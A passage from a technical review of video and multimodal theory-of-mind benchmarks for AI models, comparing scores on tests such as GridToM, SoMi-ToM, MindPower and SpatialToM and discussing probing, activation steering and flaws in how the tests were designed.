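The gap could also come from differences in scoring or in how much the model reasons before it answers. In the MindZero experiments, GPT-5.2 scored 65.0% normally and 73.5% in its thinking mode. Liao and colleagues cite the documentation for the thinking version of GPT-5.4, while *UserHarness* doesn't specify a version. *UserHarness* also counts a reply as wrong if its program can't find an answer in the required format. Neither paper reports enough detail to determine what causes the gap. The gap is smaller on MuMA-ToM, where GPT-5.4 scored 75.7% in *UserHarness*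 and 85.5% in Liao and colleagues' paper.

In the more detailed results, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored above 90% on beliefs but between 49% and 57% on goals. Gemini 3.5 Flash is among the newest models in these papers, and stronger ones have come out since, so the best current models may do better.

Gemini got 94% of the true-belief questions and 100% of the false-belief questions right, so, unlike GPT-4 in 2024, it did not confuse a character's belief with the facts. But it got only two of 75 questions (2.7%) right on goals after an updated belief, the type in which Mary closes the cabinet and leaves the chips inside. GPT-4 also scored 2.7% on this type in 2024, and Qwen3-VL-8B got one question right (1.3%). Gemini averaged 75% on the other three types of goal question.

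Yi and colleagues describe a case in which PDDL-Mind correctly recorded that Karen saw chips in a microwave and didn't take them, but GPT-4o still concluded that she was looking for chips. They examined 40 of PDDL-Mind's mistakes on the two tests and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning and 13 to errors in the record. They argue that the tests mainly measure how well a model reads a story and keeps track of events, since a correct record removes most errors. But their record also lists what each character has seen, and working that out is part of theory of mind.

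The models may be misreading where the search ends. In an updated-belief question, the description stops just after the character closes the container, which a reader could take to mean that she found what she wanted. Questions about a goal given a true belief require much the same inference, that she doesn't want something she has left behind, but in those questions she is already on her way to another container. Gemini got 67% of them right. When people had only the text, they also found the updated-belief questions hardest. Adding one more action to the description, such as Mary walking on to the next cabinet, would show whether the models can't draw the inference or assume that the search is over. With PIP-ToM's evidence rules, Gemini's score on the updated-belief questions rose from 2.7% to 98.7%.

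## Video tests that are harder to replace with text, 2025 and 2026

The methods that scored close to perfect on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM worked from written records instead of directly from the videos. In newer tests, the answers depend on details that a short description tends to leave out, such as whether a door was open or which way someone was facing.

### The same scene with the door open and closed

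*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a test built from very simple videos. Each shows a small grid from above, with three coloured rooms and two triangles representing characters. In one clip, the yellow character watches the white one enter the red room and close the door. Yellow then goes into the green room while White moves from the red room to the purple one. The question is which room Yellow thinks White is in.

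Every story has two versions, which differ in whether Yellow closes the green door. The answer is purple if the door is open, because Yellow sees White move, and red if it is closed. Li and colleagues used 500 of the 648 pairs for the test.

Matched clips control for guessing because a model that ignores the door will give the same answer to both and get exactly one right. It will score 50% on individual clips but 0% on pairs. A model that guesses separately on each clip will get both right in about 25% of pairs, as with BigToM's paired stories.

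The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, for GPT-4o, and for the model with the most correct pairs in each condition.

| Condition | Who answered | Door open (true belief) | Door closed (false belief) | Both clips right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | People | 98.0 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| Text only | Doubao 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Text only | GPT-4o | 14.2 | 100 | 14.2 |
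| Video only | People | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 |
| Video only | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 46.6 | 55.8 | 7.2 |
| Video only | GPT-4o | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| Video and text | People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Video and text | Qwen2-VL 7B | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Video and text | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |

Doubao, a Chinese model, answered every question correctly from the text alone. The text makes this fairly easy because it states whether Yellow can see what happens outside the green room. Only the video-only condition requires a model to work that out from the footage.

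GPT-4o made the opposite mistake from the one GPT-4 made on MMToM-QA. It usually attributed a false belief to Yellow, even when told in text that Yellow could see everything outside. Li and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on patterns learned from false-belief tasks, which is plausible because the plot is close to the Sally-Anne story. GPT-4o would have scored perfectly on a test with only closed doors.

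From the video alone, GPT-4o got both clips right in 28 of 500 pairs. Assuming all its answers were usable, its other scores imply that it got both wrong in another 28 and gave the same answer twice in the remaining 444. When it distinguished the clips, it was wrong as often as right. It received seven frames, including four key moments, so it probably had the frames it needed but may have misread them. Even with video and text, it correctly answered only 76% of simple questions about the characters' colours and the rooms they entered, compared with 99.9% for people.

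### Reading a belief from a model's activations

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information, so Li and colleagues also looked inside two small open models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL. They gave each model a story and a statement about a character's belief, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They did this for every attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the input. For each head, they then trained a probe, which is a simple classifier:

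*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*x*·*θ* + *b*))

Here *x* is the head's activations, *θ* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and *f* is the estimated probability that the statement is right from the character's point of view. In many heads from the middle layers onwards, the probe accurately separated right statements from wrong ones.

A probe may be able to read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use in its answer. A story about a closed green door will leave some trace of the door in the activations, along with traces of many details that don't affect the answer. The probe is trained on correct answers to pick out the traces that matter, and the model has had no such training. Probes could read the right belief from LLaVA-NeXT-Video's activations, yet the model answered both clips correctly in only 0.8% of pairs.

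For closed-door stories, the probes may also have learned to recognise hidden areas of the footage rather than beliefs. The correct examples used footage that hid whatever the character couldn't see, while the incorrect ones used the full footage.

Changing the activations is a better test of whether they matter. Li and colleagues chose the most informative attention heads and added *α* × *σ* × *θ* to each one's activations, where *θ* is a direction, *σ* is the activations' usual spread along it, and *α* sets the size of the shift. With video and text, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score on pairs rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, and Qwen2-VL's from 23.6% to 31.2%. Shifting the activations towards the view of someone who sees everything had less effect, which is some evidence that the direction matters.

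With video alone, LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved from getting both clips right in 0.4% of pairs to 16.4%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on each kind of clip rose by less than four points. If these figures come from the same run, the share of pairs in which it got both clips wrong also rose, from 1.4% to 10.8%. Much of the gain on pairs therefore came from giving the two clips different answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong.

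Qwen2-VL's results are also inconsistent. Its new scores of 60.4% with the door open and 97.4% with it closed would mean it got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, far more than the reported 31.2%. The scores may come from different settings of the push. If so, they don't show how well the model did at any one setting.

Li and colleagues repeated the probing on belief questions from MMToM-QA and again found heads that separated right statements from wrong ones. MMToM-QA has no matched videos, so they had to sort the questions into true and false beliefs by hand. They could build contrasting examples only in text, so they didn't try changing the activations. If they used the standard true-belief and false-belief questions, the right statement always says the object is in the container and the wrong one says it isn't. A probe could then succeed by detecting the word "isn't", so this check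 adds little evidence.

### A game world from inside and outside

*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and make things from them. GPT-4o controls three characters, Jack, Jane and John, who have to make something together, such as a boat. In 15 of the 35 episodes, Jane secretly tries to delay the others.

The test has 1,225 questions with three options each. In 1,050 of them, the model takes the place of one character partway through the task and must identify what materials and tools that character or another one has. In the other 175, it watches a recording of the whole episode as an outside observer and must identify what the group was making or who did what. These recordings average a little over four minutes.

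People scored 90.0% from the first-person view and 93.3% from outside. The best model, GPT-4o reasoning step by step, scored 59.5% and 82.9%. In the first-person questions, models often miscounted items. For example, when a character with 12 planks used four to make a table, the models answered as if she still had 12. They also treated plans as completed actions, such as when a character set out to collect three logs and the game reported only two. From outside, they sometimes mistook a preparatory step for the goal, or concluded that characters making doors were building a house.

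Models may not need the images much to answer many of these questions. In the first-person questions, the model gets an average of 2.4 screenshots, along with the written conversation and the game's reports on its character's actions. The outside videos have subtitles giving the conversation and the result of every action. Fan and colleagues gave the models images in all their main comparisons, so the scores don't show how much the images contributed.

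In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on illustrated stories with and without the pictures. Among 399 stories whose text was complete, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly for 87.5% without the pictures and 88.0% with them. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 93.2% without the pictures and 92.5% with them. Adding pictures to a complete text can therefore make a test multimodal without affecting strong models' scores.

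SoMi-ToM's first-person questions are also a weaker test of belief inference than their wording suggests. They are about what one character believes another has, but the official answers follow the game's record of what the other character actually has. If Jane had misled Jack about her materials, the correct answer about his belief would be marked wrong. The episodes also include sabotage by Jane, but none of the question types tests whether a model can tell if she is helping or hindering.

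### A robot that has to act

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests what models would do for the person in the video. A household robot would have to make such decisions, not just choose between statements about someone's mind. In one scenario, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around the room. The model has to describe what happened, state its own beliefs and Alice's, and say what it wants, intends and decides to do. It then lists its actions, such as walking to the fridge, opening it, taking the apple and going to Alice.

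There are 590 scenarios, made with VirtualHome and a second simulator, ThreeDWorld. In 390 of them the robot has to correct a false belief, and in the other 200 it has to infer an unstated goal, for example when a man in a wheelchair can't reach a cup.

Open models did much better when they received dialogue as text, and some scored above people on those scenarios. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models reason well about minds only when language states the beliefs and goals explicitly. But only 87 scenarios depend on dialogue, and a fifth of the scenarios were used for testing, so the comparison probably covers fewer than 20.

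The action score is the share of the annotators' listed actions that also appear in the answer. Nine trained people scored 26.3%, and GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model, scored 2.9%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 15.4% after training on the other scenarios. These figures measure overlap with one reference answer, so a sensible plan with different steps can score badly, as the low human score suggests. On one measure of how closely the decisions matched the reference, the trained model scored higher than people, 40.2 to 34.6, probably because it had learned the annotators' phrasing.

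The models' main mistake was to base their answers on the setting. When a person in a kitchen was looking for something that someone else had taken, the models predicted cleaning. GPT-4o wrongly concluded that the man in the wheelchair wanted to open a fridge.

A model can sometimes correct a false belief in these scenarios without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misinterpret the start of a scene and still act correctly if it knows where the object ended up. A robot that always fetched the last object someone moved would bring Alice her apple without considering what she thinks. A matched scenario in which Alice watches David move the apple would reveal whether a model was using this rule, as GridToM's open-door scenarios do. The prompt also contains a solved example with almost the same plot, about a mug in a dishwasher, so the general-purpose models weren't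 tested zero-shot.

### What another person can see

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) again uses VirtualHome, with 1,172 questions of 14 types. The video shows the apartment from the viewpoint of one character, the observer, who watches a second character, the partner. Of the questions, 502 are about what the partner can see, 530 are about what she knows or believes, and 140 are about how to guide or coordinate with her.

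For example, the partner sees two identical bottles on two desks. The observer then moves one, and the partner misses the pickup but sees a bottle arrive at its new place. The model is asked where she now thinks the bottle from the left-hand desk is. The right answer is that she can't be sure, because either bottle could have been moved. The observer knows which one it was, so a model that confuses the two characters' knowledge will get this wrong.

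Yin and colleagues also replaced the videos with the simulator's written records for 280 questions, 20 of each type. The records list the objects' positions, both characters' actions, and the camera positions and angles, but not what anyone saw or believed. GPT-6 Astra's overall score rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. The table shows its scores on some question types.

| What the model has to work out | From images or video (%) | With written records (%) |
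|---|---|---|
| Which object the partner can see | 75 | 95 |
| Which objects she has seen, and in what order | 60 | 85 |
| What her search shows about her beliefs | 95 | 100 |
| Where she thinks a moved object is | 25 | 45 |
| Which objects both characters have seen | 50 | 90 |
| Which of two objects she is asking for | 50 | 50 |
| Which containers she thinks the observer knows are empty | 45 | 90 |
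| Which object to collect, given her likely choice | 65 | 100 |

Text can therefore replace the video here too, but it has to include exact positions and viewing angles, which an ordinary description would leave out. The records also cover things the observer never saw, so the 26-point gain reflects extra information as well as easier reading. Yin and colleagues didn't test models on the questions alone, so it isn't clear how many answers a model could guess from the wording.

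The hardest remaining questions were about uncertainty. Fourteen of the moved-object questions required recognising that the partner couldn't know where the object was. With the written records, GPT-6 Astra did so in only five. On the 20 questions about which of two objects the partner was asking for, it answered "unsure" every time, with or without the records. That was right for ten of them, which explains both scores of 50%.

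Gemini 4 Argon did best on the full test, averaging 65.0% when asked directly and 71.7% when it kept written notes while watching. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra averaged 61.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 47.2%, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B 36.6%. The human score of 93.6% comes from the researchers themselves, who answered only 70 questions. Gemini's best score on the same questions was 75.7%.

A shortage of frames no longer seems to be the main difficulty, though it may have been for GPT-4V in 2024. On 160 questions with video, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9% with the full input and 55.0% with one frame every two seconds. Its errors more often involved confusing what the observer knew with what the partner believed the observer knew.

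The search questions are the closest to MMToM-QA. The partner has said she will collect every bottle she finds. She opens a fridge and closes it without taking anything, so she must have learned that there was no bottle inside. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% from video across all 82 questions of this type. These questions state the partner's goal, whereas the models that couldn't infer from a similar action that Mary didn't want the chips had to work out her goal themselves.

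A model can also fail to use an inference that it makes correctly when asked. In a pair of videos, two characters each had to collect an object from a different cabinet without talking. When asked, GPT-6 Astra correctly predicted which cabinet the partner would choose in each video. But when it planned the observer's move, it chose the same cabinet both times, which in one video was the partner's cabinet. This result comes from a single scenario.

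### Films, and whether simulated homes predict them

Real footage contains much that simulators leave out. In 2025, Villa-Cueva and colleagues published MoMentS, a set of multiple-choice questions about short films. It covers emotions, intentions and indirect speech as well as beliefs. Chen and colleagues note that the questions include all seven types of mental state in ATOMS, a classification from research on theory of mind in young children.

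This realism makes the right answers less certain, because they depend on how people interpret the scene. People may still agree, especially when a director has used close-ups to make a feeling obvious. Researchers also can't rerun a finished film with one door closed to see whether a model's answer changes. They can easily make such a change in a simulator, but simulated characters have few expressions and mostly look for household objects.

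Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, tested nine models on frames from MoMentS. The questions have four options, so chance is 25%. Asked directly, GPT-4o scored 70.7%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 64.8% and GPT-5.2 63.0%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of seven of the nine models. Park and colleagues think such reasoning can drift from what is visible. A prompt that asks for the visible facts first, then the situation, then the relevant social conventions worked better. It raised Gemini's score by 6.5 points and GPT-4o's by 1.6, to 72.3%, the highest in the comparison.

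None of these papers reports whether a model's score on simulated homes predicts its score on real video. *MindPower* lists real-world settings and tests on real robots as future work. The available scores weakly suggest that results on the two may differ. GPT-4o beat GPT-5.2 by almost eight points on MoMentS, but when asked directly it did no better than GPT-5.2 on MMToM-QA. The prompts and inputs differed too much for a firm conclusion. A proper check would give the same models both kinds of test under the same conditions. Alternatively, actors could perform the simulator's episodes in a real kitchen, so that only the footage changed and the questions and official answers stayed the same.
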